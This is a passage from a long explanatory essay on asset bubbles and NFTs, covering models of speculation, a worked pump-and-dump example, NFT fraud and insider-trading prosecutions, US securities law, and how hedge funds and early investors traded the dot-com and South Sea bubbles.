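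Harrison and Kreps work through a longer example, in which a share pays a dividend of either 0 or 1 each period and two groups disagree about how likely the next dividend is. After a period with no dividend, the first group would pay at most 1.33 to keep the share forever, and the second group 1.45. After a period with a dividend, the figures are 1.22 and 1.91. The second group values the share more highly in both cases, so one might expect it always to own the share, at prices of 1.45 and 1.91.

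But after a period without a dividend, the first group is more hopeful than the second that one will come next. It can buy then and sell at 1.91 when the dividend arrives, which makes the share worth 1.75 to it. Since the second group can now sell at 1.75 when the dividends stop, it will pay more than 1.91 while they last, and this raises what the first group will pay. The prices settle at 24/13, or about 1.85, after a period without a dividend and 27/13, or about 2.08, after a period with one (the article misprints the second as 2.04). Both are more than anyone would pay to hold the share forever. Harrison and Kreps assume that all investors correctly foresee the price in every future circumstance, an assumption they call heroic.

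*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002) proposes that the disagreement comes from overconfidence. Two groups see the same information, but each trusts a different part of it too much. Each group knows what the other thinks and still disagrees. As news arrives, they take turns being more optimistic, and the share changes hands each time. The theory therefore links high prices to heavy trading. Internet shares in the late 1990s had both, and they accounted for about 20% of trading in the US stock market but only 6% of its value.

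Higher trading costs shrink this kind of bubble only slightly. Owners wait for a wider gap in opinion before they sell, so they trade much less often but gain more on each sale. In Scheinkman and Xiong's numerical example, a tax of more than 1% on trades reduces the bubble by only about 10%. NFTs could therefore have had a large resale premium despite the commissions and royalties on resales.

### How many winners luck alone produces

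Suppose 10,000 traders take part in five booms, and in each one every trader has an even chance of selling before the peak. About 5,000 succeed in the first boom, 2,500 in the first two, and 312 in all five. If everyone stakes all their money each time, doubling it if they succeed and losing it if they fail, those 312 end up with 32 times what they started with and everyone else has nothing. The group as a whole has made no profit, so the concentration of gains in a few accounts doesn't prove skill.

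The same arithmetic shows why Fama asked for ten predictions from one named person. Someone chosen in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing ten even bets correctly. Among 10,000 people who guess, about ten will get all ten right, so a journalist who looks after the tenth crash for someone who predicted them all can find a person who was only guessing.

Big winners are also likely to be people who took big risks. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) describe a model in which moderately over-optimistic traders can survive in the long run. These traders hold more of the risky asset and may earn higher returns than traders with correct beliefs, whereas Friedman expected them to lose money. Some of the richest traders at the height of a boom may therefore have been too optimistic and not yet suffered losses.

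### Evidence that could tell luck from skill

Repeated success is the most useful evidence, if researchers also count the failures. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 traders are skilled and sell in time in 90% of booms, while the others still have even chances. About 592 traders then succeed in all five booms, nearly twice as many as luck alone would produce. Of those who succeeded in the first four, 64% succeed in the fifth, against 50% if everyone were guessing. A researcher could conclude that some traders have skill, but only about half of the 592 would have it, and nobody could tell from these records which ones.

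Researchers can run this kind of test on NFT traders because the ledger is public, but a trader may also win repeatedly through better access to new issues or through fraud.

The timing of sales also helps distinguish luck from foresight. Lucky traders sell throughout a boom, whereas informed traders who ride it should sell mostly in its later stages. A trader who expected a collapse would sell everything and stay out, while one who sold a CryptoPunk at the top and spent the proceeds on other NFTs probably expected the market to keep rising.

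Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) cite survey research in which American home buyers' expectations closely followed recent price rises, and stock investors expected past gains to continue, including during the internet bubble. These surveys support the idea that most buyers were sincere, but they provide little evidence about the minority who sold near the top. Public statements by individual traders are weaker evidence, because an owner who wants to sell has a reason to sound confident. Private messages written before the peak would be better evidence.

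### What sincerity and luck struggle to explain

Some bubbles form in assets whose value is hardly uncertain. *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Xiong, 2011) studied put warrants, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price by a set date. The right to sell at 5 yuan is worth almost nothing if the share trades at 20 yuan and the date is near. Between 2005 and 2008, more than a dozen Chinese warrants were almost certain to expire worthless, yet each changed hands more than three times a day, on average, at inflated prices.

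Anyone could look up the share price and the expiry date, so honest uncertainty about a new technology cannot explain what buyers paid for the warrants. Xiong stresses the combination of differing beliefs and limits on short selling, but buyers can hardly have disagreed much about the warrants' payoff. They were more likely betting on what the next buyer would pay, which is close to deliberately riding a bubble.

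A sincere believer also has no particular reason to sell near the top, so on this view every well-timed sale must be luck. The view is wrong if the same people sell in time much more often than they would by chance.

The fall in NFT prices is another difficulty for this view. Bad news about profits gave honest investors a reason to mark down dot-com shares. NFTs had no profits, and much of what their owners learned in 2022 was that fewer people wanted to buy. That should have mattered little to collectors who wanted to keep their pictures, but it was very bad news for anyone who had counted on selling.

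## The view that early profits come from fraud

Investors who ride a bubble and those who believe in it both rely on other people's enthusiasm. Some early holders instead create that enthusiasm with false stories, paid endorsements and fake sales, then sell to the people it attracts. They profit by deceiving buyers, which doesn't require skill at predicting the market.

NFTs suited such schemes. An issuer could promise whatever it liked without publishing the audited accounts required of a listed company. Few tokens of any one collection changed hands on a given day, so a little money could move the floor price. And because short selling was difficult, a sceptic who spotted a false story couldn't make money by exposing it.

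### A pump and dump in numbers

In a pump and dump, someone uses false or misleading promotion to raise a price, then sells to the buyers it attracts. Suppose a collection of 1,000 tokens has little trading and a price of about 0.1 ETH each. A promoter buys 400 of them through several wallets, which pushes the price up, and pays an average of 0.15 ETH per token.

The promoter then announces a partnership with a game studio that doesn't exist, and pays a popular video host 20 ETH to tell followers that the host has just bought in. The promoter also makes a few sales between their own wallets, known as wash trading, so that other people seem to be paying more already. When the host's followers start to buy, the promoter sells to them.

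| Stage | Tokens | Price (ETH) | Promoter pays (ETH) | Promoter receives (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet buying | 400 | 0.15 | 60 | |
| Payment to the host | | | 20 | |
| Selling as the price rises | 100 | 0.40 | | 40 |
| Selling near the top | 200 | 0.75 | | 150 |
| Selling as the price falls | 100 | 0.50 | | 50 |
| Marketplace commission of 2.5% | | | 6 | |
| Total | | | 86 | 240 |

The promoter keeps 154 ETH. Once buyers realise that there is no game studio, the price drops to 0.05 ETH, and the 400 tokens they bought for 240 ETH are worth 20 ETH. Ignoring smaller fees, their loss of 220 ETH equals the promoter's 154, the host's 20, the marketplace's 6, and the 40 gained by the earlier owners, who received 60 ETH for tokens now worth 20. Resales among buyers as the price rose changed who bore the loss, but not its size.

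The earlier owners deceived nobody, and neither did someone who happened to own ten of the other 600 tokens and sold them at 0.75 ETH. People who had no part in a fraud can also profit from it, and a lucky owner's sales may look the same on the ledger as an accomplice's.

The promoter also has an advantage over the informed traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, who can't tell how many others have noticed the overpricing. The promoter knows that the story is false, when the paid praise will stop, and when the largest holder will start selling.

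### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, the issuer takes buyers' money for a promised project and then abandons it. The issuer profits from the mint, so it doesn't need to wait for the price to rise or find buyers near the top.

The first American prosecution for NFT wire fraud concerned Frosties, a collection of cartoon figures. Reed Smith's *DOJ charges first NFT wire fraud case* reports prosecutors' allegation that Ethan Nguyen and Andre Llacuna, both 20, raised about $1.1 million in January 2022 by selling nearly 9,000 NFTs in less than an hour, for roughly $120 each. Prosecutors say the two then moved the money and closed the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, without providing rewards such as early access to virtual-world projects.

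Prosecutors charged both defendants with conspiracy to commit wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the IRS's *Two defendants charged In non-fungible token (NFT) fraud and money laundering scheme*. The case had apparently produced no conviction by November 2023, and its outcome is unclear.

That month Aurelien Michel, a French national, pleaded guilty over Mutant Ape Planet, an imitation of a better-known ape collection. He had promised buyers merchandise and giveaways that never came. According to the Department of Justice, he faced up to five years in prison for conspiring to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $1.4 million. *Rug Pull Scammer of Mutant Ape Planet Convicted in Federal First* (Lorepunk, 2023) described this as the first conviction of an NFT founder for a rug pull.

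Michel had raised $2.9 million, but his sentence was the one month he had already served after his arrest. Bloomberg's *Mutant Ape Planet NFT Fraudster Avoids Prison in Investor Scam* (2024) reported that the judge found it difficult to determine how much buyers had lost. Such losses are hard to measure because some buyers will have resold at a profit, and nobody knows what the tokens would have been worth if the issuer had kept its promises.

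Many NFT projects also failed without any fraud. Buyers are left with the same worthless tokens whether the issuer meant to build a game and ran out of money or never meant to build it. To prove fraud, prosecutors need evidence of what the issuer intended when it made the promise. Moving the money and shutting the chat channel soon after the sale is some evidence of fraudulent intent, and much stronger evidence than giving up after a year of optimistic updates.

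### Hidden payments and inside knowledge

A celebrity who praises a collection without disclosing a payment misleads fans about the reason for the praise. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, expects paid endorsers of any product to disclose their connection to the seller. The Securities Act of 1933 also requires paid promoters of securities, such as shares and bonds, to state how much they received. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle charges that she had promoted a crypto token, EthereumMax, without disclosing a $250,000 payment.

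Collectors made a related accusation about the Bored Ape Yacht Club. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2022) sought damages from the club's creator, Yuga Labs, and other defendants including Justin Bieber, Madonna and Paris Hilton, on behalf of everyone who had bought Yuga's NFTs or its ApeCoin tokens since April 2021. The collectors claimed that Yuga had colluded with celebrities to inflate prices, according to Courthouse News' *Celebrities off the hook for promoting Bored Ape NFT* (2025), but no court has found that it did.

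Other people profited from knowing in advance which NFTs were about to be promoted. Nathaniel Chastain, OpenSea's head of product, chose which NFTs appeared in a featured section of its website. Being featured usually raised an NFT's price. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Chastain* (2025), he bought about fifteen NFTs before featuring them and sold them afterwards, mostly through anonymous accounts. He made about $57,000, or roughly $3,800 per NFT.

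Users caught Nathaniel Chastain, OpenSea's head of product, because his trades were recorded on a public ledger. In August 2021 one user noticed that he had used his personal account to buy an NFT before OpenSea featured it, and nobody at the company told him to stop. In September another user traced several of his secret wallets and posted the pattern of trades on Twitter. OpenSea asked him to resign the next day.

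### Where American law draws the line

A person who thinks an asset is overpriced may generally sell it without saying so. The US Supreme Court considered silence in trade in *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). A New Orleans merchant had bought tobacco after learning, before most of the city, that the war with Britain was over, and the price then rose by 30% to 50%. The Court said that the buyer had no duty to volunteer the news but that neither side could mislead the other, and it sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the buyer had misled the seller.

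The Court took a similar view of shares in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). An employee of a printing company worked out the names of takeover targets from confidential documents and bought their shares. The Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold the shares, and silence is fraud only where there is a duty to speak. Company executives do owe such a duty to their shareholders, so if they know important unpublished news, they must disclose it or refrain from trading. Brokers and advisers have duties to their clients.

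A seller who does speak takes on more legal risk. Stating a false fact can be fraud, and so can telling a truth that misleads by leaving something out. Even an opinion can be a misstatement if the speaker doesn't hold it. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, accused Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch, of recommending internet companies that he criticized in private emails. He paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the securities industry without admitting the charges.

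The law also forbids traders in securities to fake sales, or to make a series of purchases that raises a price in order to induce others to buy. The traders in the model by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, who buy ahead of trend-followers, could come close to breaking the second rule if they set out to start the trend. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, which is difficult when each purchase is genuine and the buyer could have made it for an ordinary reason.

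### How Chastain's conviction fell apart

Prosecutors couldn't easily use insider trading rules against Chastain because NFTs probably weren't securities, as Stradley Ronon's *Second Circuit Vacates Wire Fraud Conviction of OpenSea NFT Marketplace Product Lead* points out, so they charged him with wire fraud and money laundering. Wire fraud can involve any kind of asset, but it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The prosecution therefore presented OpenSea as the victim and its unannounced choice of NFTs as the stolen property. The people who sold to Chastain just before the price rose, or bought from him just after, were not part of the charge.

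A jury convicted him in May 2023. That August, a judge sentenced him to three months in prison, fined him $50,000 and ordered him to forfeit 15.98 ETH, then worth about $26,000 (Dolmetsch, 2023).

In July 2025 the Second Circuit threw out Chastain's conviction because of two errors in the trial judge's jury instructions. The judge had told jurors that confidential information could be property even if it had no commercial value to the company, and that they could find a scheme to defraud if Chastain had departed from traditional notions of honesty and fair play. The appeals court held that fraud requires taking property, so unethical business conduct alone is not enough.

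It contrasted OpenSea with the *Wall Street Journal*, whose unpublished news the Supreme Court had treated as property in 1987. A newspaper sells news, whereas OpenSea collected the same 2.5% fee on every sale and took no payment for featuring anyone. OpenSea also invited the public to suggest NFTs for the section. Its co-founder Devin Finzer testified that he hadn't thought explicitly about whether the choices were confidential until the trades came to light.

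The jurors had asked the judge whether information counted as confidential if Chastain considered it confidential but Finzer did not. One of the three appeals judges, José Cabranes, would have upheld the conviction. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he relied largely on a passage in the *Journal* case that treats a company's exclusive use of information as the thing worth protecting.

Chastain will not face a second trial. *US drops case against ex-OpenSea executive in NFT insider trading probe* (Roy, 2026) reports that in January 2026 prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after one month, taking into account the time he had served and his decision to give up ETH then worth $47,000. He can ask for his fine back. Prosecutors filed the formal dismissal on 18 February, according to Inner City Press (2026), so the best-known NFT prosecution has ended without a conviction.

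### Why it mattered whether an NFT was a security

If an NFT is a security, its issuer must normally register the sale with the SEC and publish information about the business. A buyer in an unregistered sale can demand the money back without proving deceit. The rules on insider trading, manipulation and paid promotion of shares also apply. If an NFT is just a collectible, buyers have to rely on consumer protection law, contract law and general fraud statutes, which are harder to use against someone who only exaggerated.

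American courts treat an arrangement as a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The test comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), in which a company had sold plots of orange grove along with a contract to tend them. The seller's promises matter more than the object sold. In 1979 an appeals court applied the test to earthworms, because the seller had promised to buy the worms back at a high price and had guaranteed success.

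The SEC first applied this reasoning to an NFT issuer in August 2023. Impact Theory, a Los Angeles media company, had raised about $30 million from hundreds of investors in late 2021 by selling NFTs called Founder's Keys, according to the SEC (2023). The company had promised buyers "tremendous value". The SEC charged it with failing to register the sale, not with fraud. Impact Theory agreed to pay more than $6.1 million without admitting or denying the findings (A&O Shearman, *SEC charges Impact Theory for unregistered offering of NFTs*, 2023). Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented and raised questions about how the SEC should treat NFTs (Wolters Kluwer, 2023).

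Two weeks later the SEC brought a similar case over Stoner Cats, an animated web series whose producers financed it by selling more than 10,000 NFTs for about $800 each in July 2021. The NFTs sold out in 35 minutes. The producers paid a $1 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings, and the same two commissioners dissented.

The SEC also investigated OpenSea, a much larger target. In August 2024, OpenSea announced that the SEC had warned it of a possible lawsuit over NFTs traded on its marketplace. In February 2025, after a change of administration in Washington, Finzer said the agency had closed its inquiry without bringing a case.

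In March 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodity derivatives, published a joint interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto assets (SEC and CFTC 2026). Under this interpretation, "digital collectibles", including NFTs of artwork and music, are not securities. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* reports that CryptoPunks are a named example, and that a collectible may be treated differently if its issuer divides it into fractions.

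Orrick's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) explains that the SEC's interpretation has less legal weight than a formal rule. The *Howey* test still binds the courts, according to Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Issues Landmark Interpretation Classifying Crypto Assets*, so an issuer who sells a picture with a promise of profits may still be selling a security. But the SEC is now much less likely to bring cases over ordinary NFT collections.

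### The suit against Yuga Labs

The collectors' suit against Yuga depended heavily on how the company had marketed its NFTs. In *Real v. Yuga Labs* (2025), U.S. District Judge Fernando Olguin in California dismissed the complaint because it didn't adequately allege that the NFTs or ApeCoin were securities. He found that Yuga had advertised its apes mainly as a club membership that brought status and access to events. He considered Yuga's announcements of high sale prices a closer question, but held that such statements alone don't create a reasonable expectation of profit.

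Olguin compared Yuga with two other companies. Another federal court had found that Dapper Labs' NFTs could plausibly be securities. Dapper recorded them on its own blockchain and used pictures of rocket ships and money bags in its posts. DraftKings controlled the marketplace where its NFTs traded, so their value could have dropped to zero if it had closed that marketplace. Yuga's tokens were on the Ethereum blockchain, which Yuga doesn't control, and the plaintiffs had bought them on independent exchanges.

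Yuga also collected a fee on each resale, whether the price had risen or fallen, so it could profit while its customers lost money. Olguin thought this counted against the claim, because investors and promoters in a common enterprise should gain and lose together. A buyer may still see it as a reason to distrust the company's enthusiasm.

Olguin's ruling did not settle whether Yuga or the celebrities had misled anyone. He let the collectors try again, and their new complaint emphasizes Yuga's use of rocket and moon emojis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bored Ape NFTs Ruling Finds a Line Between Art and Investment* (2025). He had not ruled on it by late October 2025. If the securities claims fail again, the collectors can still pursue consumer protection claims.

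Margot Hoppin, a lawyer who represents both sides in crypto cases, told Bloomberg that promoters might escape securities law under this reasoning by not talking about profits. Promoters still face risk, though. The former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal settled a suit over his NFT projects for $11 million in 2025.

### How much of the boom fraud can explain

The prosecuted frauds were small. Michel took $2.9 million, and the Frosties defendants allegedly took $1.1 million. Together, these sums are less than 0.02% of the $24.9 billion of NFT trading in 2021. The comparison is rough because the frauds involved two mints in 2022, while the 2021 trading was mostly secondary sales, and because prosecutors surely missed most frauds. But even if they caught only one dollar in every hundred stolen, the total would be under 2% of that trading.

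The order of events is a better reason to doubt that fraud caused the boom. A rug pull works only if buyers are already eager. Frosties could sell nearly 9,000 tokens in under an hour because other collections had already made people rich, and Michel was imitating a project that had already succeeded. The price of art on SuperRare began to rise in 2019, long before most of these schemes. The bubble in Chinese warrants also grew even though the facts about the warrants were public.

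Fraud may still have made the boom larger. If fake early sales or paid endorsements drew in real buyers, and their purchases drew in others, the effect would be much greater than the sums the fraudsters took. The size of this effect depends partly on how many recorded sales were genuine.

Much of the hype that early holders are accused of manufacturing was lawful. Yuga told the public that its apes had sold out in a single night, and owners of NFTs praised them on Twitter while hoping to sell. A true statement made for selfish reasons can raise a price as much as a lie. Fraud explains most of the boom only if the word includes this kind of ordinary salesmanship.

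### Whether it is wrong to sell to someone who knows less

People disagreed about lawful silence long before there were stock markets. Cicero described a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on their way. The merchant can tell the Rhodians or keep quiet and sell at the famine price. The philosopher Diogenes of Babylon thought that a seller must not lie but need not reveal everything useful to the buyer. His pupil Antipater thought that the seller should hide nothing, and Cicero agreed with Antipater. Thomas Aquinas later held that justice doesn't oblige the merchant to speak, because a future fall in price is not a defect in the grain, though speaking would be more virtuous.

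One modern defence of silence is that people would have little reason to study markets if they had to give away what they learned. This makes sense for a trader who spends months working out that a company is worthless, because selling helps to correct its price. It applies less well to Chastain, who needed no research because he chose which NFTs OpenSea featured, and nobody learned anything useful about the NFTs from his trades.

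Someone who sells in a bubble usually knows less than Cicero's merchant, who has seen the other grain ships coming, and may be years too early, as Shiller was in 1996. A seller who privately thinks an NFT is overpriced has an opinion that the buyer could form from the same public evidence. The buyer may also plan to resell it next week, so few people would blame the seller much.

It is different when the seller knows something the buyer can't find out, such as that the issuer is about to abandon the project. Selling without disclosing this passes on a loss the seller knows is coming, and most people would call that wrong whether or not the law treats the NFT as a security. Some sellers argue that if they hold back, another owner will sell to the same buyer at almost the same price, which may be true of one token but is a poor excuse for someone who owns 400.

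## Can investors who see a bubble sell in time? Evidence from stock markets and experiments

An investor who thinks a price is too high can profit only by selling before it falls. The theory of deliberate riding therefore makes two claims that researchers can test separately, that some investors recognize a bubble while it is growing and that they sell in time. Stock markets offer evidence on both because large American investors have to report what they own. Laboratory markets remove the doubt about fundamental value because the experimenter sets it.

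### What hedge funds owned during the internet boom

Hedge funds are private investment funds that can sell short and whose managers take a share of the profits. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied them because they come closest to the informed traders of economic theory. In slides on the study, the two researchers list what each explanation of the boom predicts. If the funds didn't notice the bubble, they would have done as badly as everyone else when it burst. If they noticed it but found short selling too risky, they would have stayed away from technology shares. If they rode it, they would have owned a lot of these shares and tried to sell before the fall.

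Managers who control more than $100 million must file a list of their US shares with the SEC every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel took the names of hedge fund managers from lists published before 1998, so that their sample would not favor funds that later did well. The 53 managers in the sample together owned between $31 billion and $50 billion of shares from 1998 to 2000.

They defined technology shares as the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales, since many internet companies had no profits to compare prices with. These shares quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of that gain between March and December 2000.

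In the third quarter of 1999, the funds raised technology shares from 16% to 29% of their stock portfolios, while those shares rose from 14% to 17% of the whole market. Technology shares nearly doubled in price between the end of September and February. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the funds still had 31% of their stock portfolios in technology, against 21% for the market. By the end of 2000, the two figures were almost the same.

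The funds had already cut their technology holdings once, in early 1999, and the cut also appears in a later study's larger sample. That August, Stanley Druckenmiller, then chief investment officer of Soros Fund Management, admitted in the *Wall Street Journal* that the firm had been too early in predicting that the internet bubble would burst. He said this seven months before the peak, so his view wasn't hindsight. In the same quarter, his firm raised its technology holdings from under 20% of its stock portfolio to about 60%. Few other investors left such clear evidence that they bought shares after calling them a bubble.

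### Whether the funds sold before the fall

The funds as a group did not leave the technology sector in time, but technology companies didn't all peak together. Of the 1,019 share-price peaks that Brunnermeier and Nagel counted in 1999 and 2000, only 285 came in the first quarter of 2000, and 247 came in the second half of that year. So a fund could sell one company's shares near their peak and move the money into another company whose shares were still rising.

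To test this, Brunnermeier and Nagel lined up all the companies by the date each one's share price peaked. One quarter before the peak, the funds owned an average of 0.54% of a technology company's shares. By the end of the peak quarter, they owned 0.40%, and their holdings fell further while the shares lost about 20% a quarter. The funds showed much less sign of good timing with companies outside the technology segment.

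Over the whole period, the funds owned about twice as much before the peaks as after them, so they sold roughly half of their holdings in time and took the losses on the rest. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, each trader sells everything at once but some sell too late, so a group of such traders would show a similar pattern.

Brunnermeier and Nagel then calculated what an investor would have earned by copying the funds' reported technology holdings each quarter. They compared each stock with others of similar size, price-to-sales ratio and recent performance. The copied portfolio beat the comparison stocks by 4.5% in the first quarter after each report and by 2.7% in the second. Trading costs would have reduced the first figure to about 4.1%. The funds' other shares did no better than similar ones.

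The 4.5% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 quarters, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in sixteen. It also measures returns relative to other technology shares, so a fund whose shares fell 25% while similar ones fell 30% counts as a success. Other investors could not have earned it by copying the funds' holdings, because the filings became public at least 45 days after the end of the quarter.

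Brunnermeier and Nagel also assume there was a bubble. They cite an estimate that internet share prices in 2000 made sense only if the whole sector grew faster than some of the fastest-growing companies in history and investors accepted no return for decades. Pástor and Veronesi thought uncertainty about future profits could justify prices that high. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, the funds may just have been good at choosing companies. Brunnermeier and Nagel's best reply is that the funds did not show this skill outside technology.

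### The short positions that the filings leave out

The quarterly filings list what a manager owns but not its short positions. A fund that owned $30 million of technology shares and had sold short $50 million of other technology shares would appear to be betting on rising prices, though it would profit from a crash. The filings alone therefore can't show that hedge funds were riding the bubble.

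Brunnermeier and Nagel dealt with this by looking at the funds' monthly returns, which reflect every position. They measured how much a fund's return moved with the whole market and with the gap between technology shares and the market. For funds from the five largest managers, the two figures were 0.42 and 0.17.

For example, the returns of a fund with $100 behave as if it had put $17 into technology shares and $25 into the whole market, for a total of $42. Technology made up about 15% of the market on average, so the $25 includes $3.75 of technology shares. After subtracting short sales, the fund's total bet on technology is $20.75, or 49% of its $42 in stocks. So the funds sold short mainly to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market.

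Brunnermeier and Nagel repeated the calculation, letting the figures change from month to month, and found a positive bet on technology for almost the whole period. The exceptions were funds that specialize in short selling. They made no particular bet against technology until July 1999 and had a large one by March 2000, which was excellent timing. But they managed only 0.3% of all hedge fund money.

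The returns support the conclusion that hedge funds as a group stood to gain from rising technology shares. They provide less support for the claim that the funds sold their shares in individual companies before each peak, because that result comes only from the filings. A fund might have kept its shares in a company and bought options that would pay out if the price fell, and no filing would list those options. The filings are also quarterly, so they miss shares that a fund bought and sold between filings.

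Filings also don't show why a manager sold. A manager who sells whenever one company takes up too much of the portfolio will sell many shares near their peak without expecting a crash. However, allocations of newly issued shares don't explain the funds' large technology holdings. Banks were said to reward favored clients with shares in new companies at the issue price, but Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the funds favored technology companies just as strongly when those companies had been listed for more than a year.

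### Soros and Tiger

Tiger Management, whose founder Julian Robertson refused to buy internet shares, sold nearly all of its technology holdings in 1999. Its Jaguar fund appears to have been slightly short of technology shares from January 1999 to March 2000. Clients took out about a quarter of the fund's money in the last three months of 1999, even though Tiger had doubled the notice required for withdrawals from three months to six in October. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that he would close the firm.

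Shleifer and Vishny had described this danger in theory. Robertson was right about the price and lost his business anyway.

Soros's Quantum Fund attracted new money while technology shares rose. When the shares fell, the fund still had a large part of its portfolio in them, and clients began to withdraw their money. Even so, it did better than Tiger. Druckenmiller had recognized the bubble, but he first sold too early and then held on too long.

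Both cases fit the theory so well that they call for caution. Brunnermeier and Nagel could track clients' money for only these two of the five largest managers, and they present the cases as illustrations. Still, the cases show why a manager who sees a bubble may prefer to ride it. Milton Friedman, who had argued that speculators correct wrong prices, said in 2001 of the internet boom, "Had I followed my own advice, I would have lost my shirt."

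### Who bought when the institutions sold

The 53 managers owned about 0.3% of all US shares, too little to move the market. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) covers all investors, tracing who bought Nasdaq computer and software shares from 1997 to 2002. It includes an average of 517 companies a day and leaves out Microsoft because it was so large. Its index of these shares rose more than fivefold before March 2000.

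They first worked out who had put new money in. Rising prices make a holding worth more even if the investor buys nothing, so they subtracted price gains. They also separated the purchases that mutual fund managers chose to make from those that followed automatically when the public put money into the funds.

| Share of technology purchases | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
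|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| Total purchases | $159.0 billion | $74.6 billion |

All three groups could buy at once because companies were issuing new shares and their insiders were selling. Institutions' demand for technology stocks was unusually high compared with the rest of the stock market, where they made only 31% of purchases during the boom. Even without technology-oriented mutual funds and hedge funds, institutions made 56.3% of the purchases of technology stocks.

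Griffin and colleagues studied the weeks around the peak using Nasdaq trading records, which identify the brokers on both sides of each trade. They sorted more than 500 brokers by type of customer. Institutions' net purchases peaked on 7 March 2000, two days before the technology index did. From 8 March to the end of April, the main institutional groups sold 0.87% of the sector's total value. Most groups of individual investors were buying, especially the customers of discount brokers, who trade cheaply and without advice. The index fell 8.5% by 27 March and another 31.6% by 28 April.

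Mutual fund customers withdrew almost no money in those weeks, so the managers who sold did so by choice. Institutions bought individual companies' shares until the day before their price peaked and then began to sell, while individuals kept buying. Griffin and colleagues conclude that institutions drove prices up and then brought them down, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts.

The table also shows that institutions made 36.4% of the purchases, about $27 billion, in the year when the index lost 73% of its value. Some sold in March and April, but as a group they were net buyers during the crash. Independent investment advisers bought heavily in the two quarters after the peak. Among the largest companies, those that institutions had bought most heavily in the year before the peak lost more over the next two years than those that individuals had bought. Much of that difference arose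 because institutions had chosen companies with higher prices relative to sales.

Institutional investors also differ in experience. Greenwood and Nagel (2009), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that the public put large sums into young managers' funds before the peak, which increased the effect of those managers' decisions. Investors who sold to institutions were therefore not always selling to experts.

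The trading records are also imperfect, because Griffin and colleagues know the type of broker, not the customer, and some brokers served both groups. The correlation across companies between their quarterly totals for institutions and the official filings was only 0.27, although it was higher for companies with many institutional owners.

### Buying shares that were clearly too expensive

Most evidence about the internet boom doesn't rule out that investors honestly thought the prices were fair. Griffin and colleagues examined trading in six cases where that explanation is much less plausible, all identified by the economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler in 2003. In each, a parent company had sold a small part of a subsidiary to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders.

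Suppose the parent still owns 80% of a subsidiary that the market values at $50 billion, so its stake is worth $40 billion. If the market values the whole parent at $30 billion, that implies the parent's other businesses are worth minus $10 billion. Anyone who wants the subsidiary's shares can get them more cheaply by buying the parent, so the subsidiary is too expensive whatever its prospects.

Institutions bought an average of 1.5% of these subsidiaries' market value between 60 and 12 days before the overpricing disappeared. They sold heavily in the last 12 days, while customers of discount brokers kept buying. Of the stock market evidence, this comes closest to showing that investors who could see a price was wrong bought anyway and sold in time. But it covers only six companies, and the institutions that bought may not have worked out that the shares were overpriced.

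### Hoare's Bank and the South Sea bubble

Older records show more about one investor's reasoning and luck but less about investors in general. The South Sea Company, founded in 1711, turned British government debt into its own shares. According to the online article *South Sea Bubble (1720)*, the share price reached about ten times face value in summer 1720 and was back near its starting level by December.

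Temin and Voth (2004), in *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, studied the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a fairly new London bank that dealt in South Sea shares. They argue that the bank knew the shares were in a bubble and bought them because riding it was profitable. It made more than £28,000. Neither limits on short selling nor nervous clients of the kind who ruined Tiger held the bank back. Temin and Voth conclude that informed investors did not attack the bubble, since none could end it alone, and that they may attack only when some event prompts them to act together. They also tested whether the bank was merely lucky and wrote that its record "was not due to chance" (quoted in Baeckelandt 2013).

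One bank is a small sample, and it may be unrepresentative. Banks that badly misjudged the 1720 bubble were more likely to fail, and the ledgers of failed banks seldom survive. Velde (2025) notes that historians know less about institutional investors of the period than about individuals.

The known individual cases suggest that buying early mattered more than selling at the right time. Thomas Guy, a long-standing investor in the company, sold his shares at an average price of £420, about half their later peak, according to the magazine Financial History (2018). He had paid less than a quarter of that, so he still more than quadrupled his money. He then lost part of the gain by selling call options, which gave others the right to buy shares from him at a fixed price. He correctly expected a crash, but the options expired about a month before it came.

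According to Financial History, South Sea Company shareholders who had bought early enough made large profits even if they held their shares throughout 1720, because part of the money from later buyers stayed in the company. Isaac Newton sold at a profit, but he bought again near the top and reportedly lost about £20,000.

### An exit written into the contract

Some investors can take part in a boom without guessing when it will end. A blank-cheque company, or SPAC (special purpose acquisition company), raises money from the public before it has any business. It then looks for a private company to merge with, usually within about two years. Investors typically pay $10 for a share and part of a warrant, a right to buy another share later at a set price. The SPAC puts the money in a trust account.

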